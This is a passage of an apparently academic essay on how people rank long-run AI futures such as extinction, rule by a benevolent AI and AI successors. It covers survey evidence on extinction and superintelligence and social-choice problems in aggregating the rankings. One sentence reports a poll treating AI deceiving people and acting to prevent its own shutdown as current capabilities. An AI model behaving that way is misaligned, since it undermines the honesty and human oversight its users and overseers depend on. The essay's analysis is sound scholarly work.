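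People can probably recognize misery in a scenario they view alone, but find it harder to judge how much control humans keep without a comparison. A comfortable life under an AI guardian may sound attractive alone, but less so beside an equally comfortable life under an elected government. Side-by-side comparison gives people more information, so it is usually the better basis for a policy. But it can exaggerate differences that the inhabitants of either world would rarely notice.

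Some answers reflect misunderstanding. Sampson and colleagues cite a study in which more than 40 per cent of people didn't realise that a time trade-off with a ten-year limit implied a shorter life. They also cite a review of 66 studies, 36 of which excluded some responses because of how those responses related to being dead. Excluding confused answers is sensible, but an answer like Farid's could look confused to a researcher who can't imagine anyone holding his view.

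### Whether there is a preference to find

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while being questioned, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than report one they already had. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated this in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. Students still generally offered more for the better of two similar products.

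Consistent answers are weak evidence that a preference existed before the survey, because people may base their later answers on a number suggested by the first question. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* includes a check on whether the weights people give to different features of health predict their later choices. A similar check would catch careless answers about AI futures, but not answers based on a suggested number.

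Plott has argued that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, as traders do in a market. This works for groceries, which people buy every week, but nobody can practise choosing between extinction and AI rule. However, Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on regulation to change as people learn more about living with AI.

A constructed preference can still deserve respect. Jurors have no opinion about the defendant when a trial begins, and we take their verdict seriously because of how they reached it. Some preferences are much firmer than others. Hardly any change of wording would lead most people to rank a massacre above a free and flourishing humanity, but someone who gives subordination a value of 0.7 might well give it 0.5 next week. A researcher who uses several methods and reports the range will learn which answers stay roughly the same across them.

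### Transformative experience

Better questions can't help if people can't know what they are being asked about. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences can't be known in advance. Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and becoming one will also change what you care about. Your vampire friends all say they love it, but that may be because their preferences changed too. If a rational choice requires you to imagine each outcome and judge how good it would be for you, you can't make this one rationally. Even if you could foresee your new preferences, you would have to decide whether they or your present ones should count.

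Life under a superintelligent guardian could be transformative in both ways. Nobody has lived with a mind so much more capable than any human, and people who grew up with one might want things we would find strange. When Elif says 0.7, she may be valuing little more than her own picture of that life.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If Elif thinks subordination is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9 to her, she can use the average, 0.6. But someone deciding whether to become a vampire can base their probabilities on what existing vampires report. Nobody can report on life under a superintelligence, so Elif has to rely on distant comparisons, such as colonial rule or childhood.

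People can also judge some outcomes without experiencing them. We don't need to have been eaten by a shark to know that it would be bad, and we know enough to reject a human zoo. After extinction, there would be nobody left to experience anything. Many reasons for ranking futures also don't depend on how life feels. Someone can object to a ruler that nobody can remove without knowing what it is like to live under one. Paul's argument therefore most undermines judgements about comfortable subordination, where the main attraction is the quality of people's lives.

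### Adaptive preferences

Even if we could ask people who live under AI rule, their answers might not be a better guide, because they may have come to approve of it for lack of an alternative. The philosopher Jon Elster called this an *adaptive preference* and compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows in India at the time were a particularly deprived group. According to Sampson and colleagues, Sen thought satisfaction was a fundamentally flawed basis for social choices and wanted to look instead at what people are able to do and be.

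In a survey in the year 2300, 95 per cent of the guardian's subjects might say they approve. If they had learned to expect no say in anything, we could infer as little about their situation from this result as we could about the widows' health from the widows' answers.

One reply is that adaptation can involve learning. People with serious disabilities often rate their lives much higher than other people expect, partly because they have found new ways to do what matters to them, and others underestimate how well these work. Dismissing their answers as sour grapes would be insulting. The guardian's subjects might likewise have discovered that they don't miss political power.

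Another option is Sen's approach, which measures people's opportunities alongside their satisfaction. A researcher could find out whether the subjects can get accurate information, organise, move elsewhere and overrule decisions about their own lives. But someone still has to decide which opportunities matter, and people alive today have also adapted to their circumstances. Many of us say we wouldn't want to live for 160 years, but the guardian's subjects, who live that long, might think we say so only because we can't.

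## What surveys have found about people's preferences

Researchers have asked people how bad human extinction would be, how much governments should do to prevent it, and whether companies should build superintelligence, but they have rarely asked anyone to choose among whole futures. Probably the largest survey to do so covered Tegmark's twelve scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark heads, ran it in 2017 to accompany his book *Life 3.0*.

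### A survey of Tegmark's scenarios

The Institute reported that 14,866 people took part. They were asked which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. The Institute presented the answers as charts, which it planned to update as more people responded, and gave no percentages in its text.

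We could learn little about the general public even from exact percentages. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but these people chose to take part, and many were presumably interested in a book about superintelligence. Some may have known the scenarios only from Conn's one-sentence summaries. The summary of Benevolent Dictator mentions that most people in that world approve of their ruler, which makes the scenario more attractive to readers who haven't yet considered what the ruler's strict rules are.

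Asking people for their favourite scenario also splits the vote among similar scenarios, which helps any outcome that only one scenario represents. Suppose 60 per cent of people want humans to keep final control and divide evenly among the five survival scenarios. Each gets 12 per cent, so Benevolent Dictator could come first with 20 per cent. The separate question about who should be in control avoids this problem, but neither question shows how people rank the outcomes they like least. Someone who picks Egalitarian Utopia might prefer Zookeeper to Conquerors or the reverse.

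### How bad is the last step to extinction?

Psychologists have studied extinction more carefully. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99 per cent to 80 so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

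In the control group of 257 British adults, 82.9 per cent ranked the outcomes in the expected order. Of those 213 people, only 23.5 per cent thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent of people dying was the greater one. Parfit thought it was much greater, but predicted that most people would disagree.

Four other groups of about 250 people each saw a different version:

- In the *zebra* version, the catastrophe killed 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras.
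- In the *sterility* version, it left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
- The *reminder* version used the original outcomes but asked people to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.
- The *utopia* version promised that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way".

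Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 American adults. They ran only the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the percentage of people giving the expected order who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was greater.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
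|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebra | 44.3 | 34.6 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 46.6 | 28.8 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50.3 | 39.5 | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

Schubert and colleagues' explanation for the zebra result is that people feel strongly for human victims and so concentrate on the number of deaths, 80 per cent of which have already happened before the final step. With zebras, people feel less for each victim, and more people notice the loss of the species. The result therefore doesn't mean that people care more about zebras than about humans. The sterility version should have a similar effect because nobody dies. It did in Britain, but in the American sample the difference from the control group was too small to rule out chance.

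In the sterility version, where extinction would come without killing, 82.5 per cent of the British group and 91.6 per cent of the American group ranked universal sterility last. They may still agree with Narveson about voluntary childlessness, because in this scenario a catastrophe took the choice away.

The people committed to reducing existential risk mostly agreed with Parfit without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues take this as evidence that the question measures something that affects how people act. That seems plausible, but the researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and specialist social media groups, where many had probably already come across Parfit's argument. The figure of 85.7 per cent also comes from only 28 people.

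### Why the order stayed the same while the distances moved

Across the versions, between 78 and 90 per cent of the British participants gave the expected order, while the share who thought the final step was greater more than tripled. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let the death of each 1 per cent of the population count as 1 unit of badness, and let *L* be the extra badness of losing humanity's future. Then

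no catastrophe = 0,

80 per cent die = 80,

everyone dies = 100 + *L*.

The order is the same for every positive *L*, because extinction includes everything bad about the smaller catastrophe and adds more. But the final step has a size of 20 + *L*, which exceeds 80 only if *L* is more than 60. So a person has to think that losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60 per cent of the people now alive. On a scale where extinction is 0 and no catastrophe is 1, the smaller catastrophe is worth

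(20 + *L*) ÷ (100 + *L*),

which is 0.2 when *L* is 0, 0.5 when *L* is 60, and 0.92 when *L* is 900.

The reminder probably raised *L* for people who hadn't thought about the future. The utopia version did this too, but it also changed the outcomes, since extinction now destroyed something much better. Its result shows that people's judgements depend on how good they expect the future to be, and not only on what they attend to. In a separate study of 183 Americans, with no manipulation, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51).

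A person who expects the future to be terrible has a negative *L*. If *L* is below −20, she should rank the catastrophe that kills everyone above the one that leaves a fifth of humanity alive. Some of the 44 British control participants who gave an unexpected order may have expected such a future, while others may have misread the task. The researchers did not ask any of them the second question, so the 50 people who chose the final step were 23.5 per cent of those asked but 19.5 per cent of the whole group.

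It isn't clear which version comes closest to people's considered views. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the control group often neglected the long term, and note that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the final step. But reminding people to consider long-term consequences also hints at the answer the researchers expect. Half of the reminded British participants still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths mattered more, and some of them may simply have a low *L*. The 183 Americans were on average close to neutral about whether an extra happy person makes the world better (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7), roughly as the intuition of neutrality predicts.

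### One priority among several

Most people call extinction bad, but not everyone does. In Schubert and colleagues' American study, 78 per cent chose "bad" over "not bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked instead about extinction within the next 100 years and offered a middle answer:

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
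|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, July 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| 143 Chinese, February 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| 251 Americans, March 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The Chinese and American answers are nearly the same, but a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, since a random sample of 143 people would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The question's wording may partly explain why people chose the middle answer. When the 251 Americans rated extinction from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), 73.7 per cent chose a number above the midpoint. That is more than had just called extinction bad, so some people who had answered "neither" or "good" must have chosen a number above the midpoint.

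Most participants pictured extinction as a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. Their strongest reasons included the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress, and a duty to protect future generations. In these samples, the first two positions on extinction therefore both have some supporters, but the third, that it could be an improvement, has few.

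The answers about priorities are harder to reconcile. Of the 185 Americans, 62.7 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Yet when the 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average:

| Issue | Average place (1 = most important) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
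| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transport | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

The two samples consist of different people, but the format probably explains most of the contrast. People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, but to rank one issue higher they have to rank another lower. Extinction came sixth of eight on average, but people disagreed widely about it. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, would be about 2.3 if people had placed an issue evenly across all eight positions. For extinction it is 2.73, so people must have put it near the top or the bottom more often than in the middle.

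Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. The median answer among the 185 Americans was 30 per cent, while their median estimate of the actual chance was 5 per cent. In China the medians were 40 and 15 per cent. Among the Americans, 71.4 per cent set the required likelihood above their own estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not be the highest priority now. Since 62.7 per cent of the same people had agreed that it should be, at least 34 per cent must have given both answers.

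### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the highest priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction. Coleman and colleagues expected the comparison to draw attention to how much more is at stake when the whole species might die. The comparison lowered the median likelihood required for extinction from 20 per cent in the control group to 9.5 per cent.

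Participants then chose how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although the second group had lowered the threshold that extinction needed to meet, there was no clear sign that it gave preventing extinction more priority.

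A second experiment, with 568 Americans, taught half of them to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The 10-to-15-minute training used examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands. Most trainees passed the practice questions, and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey. The trainees' priorities were almost identical to the control group's (−0.69 and −0.68). But the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, which gave them less reason to prioritise preventing it.

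Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. They also suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the training to extinction, or may already have reasoned in roughly the way it taught. People may also care most about those who are suffering now, a possibility the researchers say they didn't examine closely. Despair about preventing extinction is a less likely explanation, since 92.4 per cent of the 185 Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Some of them may still doubt that extra money would achieve much.

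The two control groups give some reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. One leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54) and the other towards current issues (−0.68), apparently on the same scale and with the same five issues. That gap is about twelve times the difference the city question made. The groups answered different questions beforehand, and only the first had just read a scenario in which everyone in the world would certainly die if the risk came about. Framing may therefore change people's priorities even when an argument does not, which would fit the work on constructed preferences.

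### Polls on superintelligence and human control

The Future of Life Institute has also commissioned polls of the American public. It campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in the results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports one such poll of 2,000 adults, conducted in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The questionnaire described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks.

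In the Future of Life Institute's survey *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of respondents wanted developers either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never to build it, including 30 per cent who chose "never". Only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark used this last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 per cent includes people with no opinion and about 11 per cent who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

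Other pollsters have also found support for regulation. The Institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 69 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. This makes it less likely that the Institute's choice of questions explains the general direction of its results, although it could still explain the exact percentages.

For a ranking of futures, the most relevant part is a list of possible reasons not to build superhuman AI. People rated each one separately, and these percentages called it a good reason:

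| Reason not to build superhuman AI | All adults | High AI knowledge | Low AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |

Extinction, loss of control and rule by a few humans received practically the same score, but this doesn't show that Americans think these outcomes are equally bad. How good a reason is depends on how likely the outcome is as well as how bad it would be, so a person who thinks extinction is far worse than loss of control but much less likely could rate them the same. The scale also stops at "very good reason", so someone who gives two outcomes the top rating might still think one is a thousand times worse than the other.

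Twenty-three per cent called extinction a *bad* reason not to build the technology. Some of them probably thought the danger was imaginary, and others may have misunderstood the phrase "bad reason not to develop". Presumably few meant that extinction would be acceptable. People could also call extinction a good reason without being worried about it themselves. In a March 2025 YouGov poll that the Institute cites, only 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race.

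The differences between knowledge groups look large partly because of how Bryson Gillette measured knowledge. The survey asked what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving people and acting to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone already inclined to believe in dangerous AI would score higher. Self-described experts tended to have views closer to those of the low scorers.

A later poll, *AI Principles* (2026), apparently also by the Future of Life Institute, dealt with control more directly. It surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Eighty-three per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and choose whether to delegate decisions to it, and 4 per cent disagreed. Seventy-two per cent agreed that AI development must not drastically narrow the choices open to humanity or permanently weaken people's control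 over what comes next, while 7 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent weren't sure. The second principle comes close to rejecting subordination as defined here.

The principles are easy to endorse because they mention no drawbacks. Another question in the poll did offer a choice, and 77 per cent chose human control while 11 per cent chose more independence for AI. But the statement for human control also included an off-switch and honest companies, while the other mentioned only speed, scale and good engineering. Nobody had to choose between an elected government and an AI under which people would live much better. Ana and Ben, who disagree sharply about life under AI rule, would both have chosen human control.

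### Worry about everything

A study without a campaigning sponsor suggests that near-equal ratings are partly a product of the method. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A person's similar ratings for extinction and loss of control may therefore mostly reflect how worried that person is about AI in general.

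Respondents worried most about misinformation, followed by scams, authoritarian control and the loss of jobs. Superintelligence and ceding control to AI were listed separately, and neither made the top four. Extinction wasn't on the list. This ranking doesn't necessarily mean that people would prefer living under a superintelligence to living with misinformation, because deepfakes and scams already exist, and people worry more about what they expect to encounter soon.

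The suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin. Travis M. suggests that participants either thought such suffering was unlikely or didn't think it would matter morally. The difference is important for futures with billions of digital minds, because evidence that machines can suffer could change the first group's rankings but not the second's.

### Subordination against extinction

No study was found that directly asks people to compare subordination with extinction, though one may exist. Surveys about AI successors are also hard to find, apart from the 2017 survey, which included the Descendants option. There is also little evidence from outside the West. The only non-Western sample found on how bad extinction would be is Coleman and colleagues' 143 Chinese participants, who answered no questions about AI rule.

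There is more research on AI decision-making, but it covers smaller decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that people are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey on decisions such as diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. In the later wave, fewer people wanted AI to decide while a human stood by to intervene, except in hiring, where the share rose from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent.

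Growing familiarity with AI evidently hasn't made people keen to hand important decisions over to it. But letting AI make diagnoses doesn't subordinate people to it if they can take the job back. A person could also insist on a human judge in her own case and still think an AI would do better than politicians at preventing wars.

A Cold War poll offers a loose comparison. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, a web page on American civil defence, 82 per cent of Americans polled during the Berlin Crisis of 1961 preferred nuclear war to communism. The page doesn't name the pollster or give the exact question, so the figure deserves caution. Many respondents may have expected to survive a nuclear war, or even win it, so preferring war didn't necessarily mean preferring extinction. Some were probably declaring their loyalty more than weighing two futures. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume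 that nearly everyone would accept subordination to avoid mass death.

Researchers could easily adapt Schubert and colleagues' experiment by asking participants to rank three futures: one in which humans govern themselves, one in which an AI that nobody can remove governs them for good, and one in which everyone dies. Participants would then say which difference is greater, that between their first and second choices or that between their second and third. The order would probably be less stable than in the original, where the catastrophe that kills everyone includes all the deaths of the one that kills 80 per cent. Extinction doesn't include life under AI rule, so participants could have reasons to rank either one as worse.

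Reminding people about the long term could even make them disagree more. A longer future gives Ana more reason to prefer life under AI rule to extinction. Farid would choose extinction, because he thinks every further generation under the AI makes subordination worse. If a sample contained enough people of both kinds, the average answer might hardly change while their disagreement grew.

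## From individual rankings to a collective one

Even a perfect survey would give a government only individual rankings. The government would still need to combine them, because Ana, Ben and Farid will all have to live with the same future. The obvious method is a majority vote on each pair of futures, but the results can contradict one another even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

### A majority that goes in circles

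Take Dana's two futures, Successors (free, conscious AIs living well after humanity's peaceful end) and Guardianship (comfortable human life under a benevolent AI that nobody can remove), and add a third. In Stagnation, humans govern themselves, but knowledge and living standards never improve again. Three groups of equal size rank them:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanists | Stagnation | Guardianship | Successors |
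| Progressives | Guardianship | Successors | Stagnation |
| Liberals | Successors | Stagnation | Guardianship |

All three rankings are reasonable. Humanists want our species to continue, preferably governing itself. Progressives want civilisation to advance, preferably with humans in it. Liberals object most to one kind of mind ruling another, and otherwise favour progress.

Humanists and liberals prefer Stagnation to Guardianship, humanists and progressives prefer Guardianship to Successors, and progressives and liberals prefer Successors to Stagnation. Each future therefore loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also presents it with a group divided into thirds.

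Unlike Carla's cycle, this one comes only from adding up the votes. It gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If a parliament first chooses between Stagnation and Guardianship, then puts the winner against Successors, Successors wins. Starting with Guardianship against Successors leads to Stagnation, and starting with Stagnation against Successors leads to Guardianship.

### Arrow's theorem

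A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of modest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
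- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.

**Theorem (Arrow).** With three or more options and at least two people, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

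Majority voting violates social ordering, as the cycle shows. The *Borda count*, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, always produces a ranking but violates independence. With 2 points for the top place, 1 for the middle and 0 for the bottom, our three futures tie. But suppose Successors is split into two versions, one in which the AIs keep a museum of human history and one in which they don't, and everybody slightly prefers the one with the museum. With points running from 3 to 0, Successors with a museum gets 6, Guardianship 5, Stagnation 4 and Successors without a museum 3. Successors now wins instead of tying, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original three.

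Whoever draws up the list of futures can influence the collective ranking by splitting an outcome into several scenarios, though the effect depends on the voting rule. In the survey of Tegmark's scenarios, people could pick only one favourite, so splitting an outcome would have hurt it by dividing its supporters' votes, whereas in a Borda count splitting can help.

Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep the other four conditions but allow ties to be inconsistent, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. He showed that all such rules create an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and whose members can each block any result. International bodies where the great powers hold vetoes work similarly, and they often fail to reach a decision.

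### Why the three labels rarely produce a cycle

The cycle can arise only if each future is ranked first by some people, second by others and last by others. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, found a general condition, called *value restriction*, that prevents such cycles. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, prove a version for an odd number of voters who never rank two options equal. If every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking.

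Survival, subordination and extinction meet this condition if everyone puts extinction last, but it is enough that nobody puts extinction first. Farid prefers extinction to subordination, but he can't cause a cycle because he prefers survival to both. In a cycle, a majority would have to prefer extinction to one of the other outcomes, and a majority would have to prefer that outcome to the third. Two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, and that voter would rank extinction first, which we have assumed nobody does.

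A few people who welcome extinction wouldn't matter in practice either, because a cycle can occur only if a majority prefers extinction to survival or to subordination. With an even number of voters, ties can still make the collective ranking inconsistent. Suppose Farid votes with one other person, who ranks subordination first, survival second and extinction last. Extinction ties with subordination and subordination ties with survival, yet both voters prefer survival to extinction. In an electorate of millions, exact ties are too rare to worry about.

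However, this consistency may come from the labels. Stagnation is a kind of survival, Guardianship a kind of subordination, and Successors a kind of extinction. If a pollster asked our humanists, progressives and liberals about the three labels alone, they would probably picture a free and prosperous humanity, an oppressive machine and a massacre. They would all rank extinction last, so the majority would be consistent. If the pollster described the three detailed futures instead, the cycle would return. Adding a massacre as a fourth option wouldn't remove the cycle, since everyone would rank it last and the other three would still form a cycle.

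Majority voting also works if people place the futures along the same line and like each one less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then wins. If the line runs from human control to no humans at all, the order is Stagnation, Guardianship, Successors. Humanists and progressives fit this pattern, but liberals prefer both ends to the middle. Some political scientists think discussion can lead people to see an issue along the same line, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. Christian List and others reported evidence in 2013 that this sometimes happens. Deliberative panels might therefore make a collective decision possible without producing agreement.

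### Comparing one person's loss with another's gain

The political scientist William Riker read Arrow's theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information. Lotteries add information, such as Ana's value of 0.95 for subordination and Ben's of 0.10. But Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with such numbers, unless we can compare them between people.

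Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose between certain subordination and the plan that gives a 60 per cent chance of survival and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. The plan lowers Ana's expected value from 0.95 to 0.60, a loss of 0.35, and raises Ben's from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50. If a unit on Ana's scale counts as much as a unit on Ben's, the plan is better overall. If the gap between extinction and survival matters one and a half times as much to Ana as to Ben, her loss counts as 0.525, which is more than his gain, so the plan is worse. We can't learn how to weigh one scale against the other from the gambles Ana and Ben would accept, because each gamble compares outcomes for only one person.

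People make rough comparisons between one person and another all the time, as when a nurse decides which of two patients is in more pain, and rough comparisons are often enough. In this example, the plan is better as long as Ana's unit counts for less than about 1.43 of Ben's (0.50 ÷ 0.35), so nobody has to find the exact exchange rate. The economist Lionel Robbins thought there was no such rate to find. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) quotes his 1938 remark that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow held a similar view.

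Another option is to ask people to grade each future, for example as "excellent", "acceptable" or "terrible", and rank the futures by their middle grade. This method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Someone who calls all but the worst futures "good" would distort the result.

Ignoring how strongly people prefer an outcome also has drawbacks. If six people would each gain 1 unit from a handover to AI and four would each lose 2, a majority approves it although the total falls by 2. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that weighting votes by what each voter has at stake gives the highest total. In practice, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their stake.

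### People and machines without a vote

All these methods start from a fixed list of voters, but long-run futures have no such list, because the choice between them affects who will be born. If the people from each possible future could vote today, each group might well favour the future that contains it. On Sagan's figures, future people would also outvote everyone now alive by tens of thousands to one.

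Someone alive today has to speak for people not yet born, and can only guess what they would want. The guess is fairly safe for clean air or freedom from torture, but much less safe for political control, since a guardian could raise its subjects to approve of its rule.

If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, it would be hard to justify leaving them out of a decision about their own future. But if each mind had one vote, a company could design a system to share its preferences, then make enough copies overnight to win any referendum. Giving all AI systems together a fixed share of the vote would remove the advantage of copying, but someone would have to set that share, and presumably only humans would vote on it.

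### Disputes over facts and disputes over values

Much of the disagreement about AI is about causes, forecasts and present facts rather than what people want. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* examines 209 conclusions about existential risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Using several language models, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and judged 7,526 of them contradictory. They then looked for the roots of each dispute, the points of conflict that don't depend on any other. On average, 40 per cent of the roots concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values.

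For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure could be irreversible.

This is useful evidence about podcast guests, but it may understate disputes over values. Speakers often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the premises about what is desirable. We should also expect few disputes over values when the topic is existential risk, because nearly everyone dislikes the outcome. When the guests discussed AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. The choice between Guardianship and Successors is probably more like the debate about companions, because it also depends on what people think is worth having.

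Voting on facts and values together can produce odd results. Suppose three people would each support a handover only if they think the AI would stay kind *and* that kind AI rule is better than human rule:

| | Would the AI stay kind? | Is kind AI rule better? | Support a handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | yes | yes | yes |
| Hugo | yes | no | no |
| Ines | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

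A majority accepts each reason for a handover, yet a majority rejects the handover itself. Legal scholars know this problem from courts with several judges. A sensible response is to settle the factual question by evidence instead of by vote.

Majority voting can sometimes help answer questions of fact as well. Condorcet also proved that if each person is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so their judgements aren't independent. No one can check whether they do better than chance on an event that has never happened, either. If they do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority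 less reliable.

### Agreement on disasters

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives a plausible reason why people agree more easily on disasters than on ideals. Mass suffering, extinction and permanent disempowerment are bad under nearly all value systems, but describing a good future requires many choices that people disagree about. A monk, a scientist and a football fan want very different lives, but all three need to be alive and reasonably free to live them.

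The agreement is narrower than it looks, partly because "mass suffering" already implies that the outcome is bad. People would agree just as readily that "flourishing" is good. They agree less when the descriptions are more neutral. About a quarter of Americans in the surveys called extinction neither good nor bad, and some people in the handover dispute would welcome permanent AI rule if it were kind. People who agree that two outcomes are disasters can also disagree about which is worse, as Ana and Farid do.

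Agreement on extinction doesn't automatically extend to *existential catastrophe* either. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, a definition that depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions most people don't share. Many people would see nothing terrible in Ord's example of a contented society without technology. The claim about disasters holds best for violent, unwanted extinction and becomes doubtful as the definition widens.

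### What a partial ranking can decide

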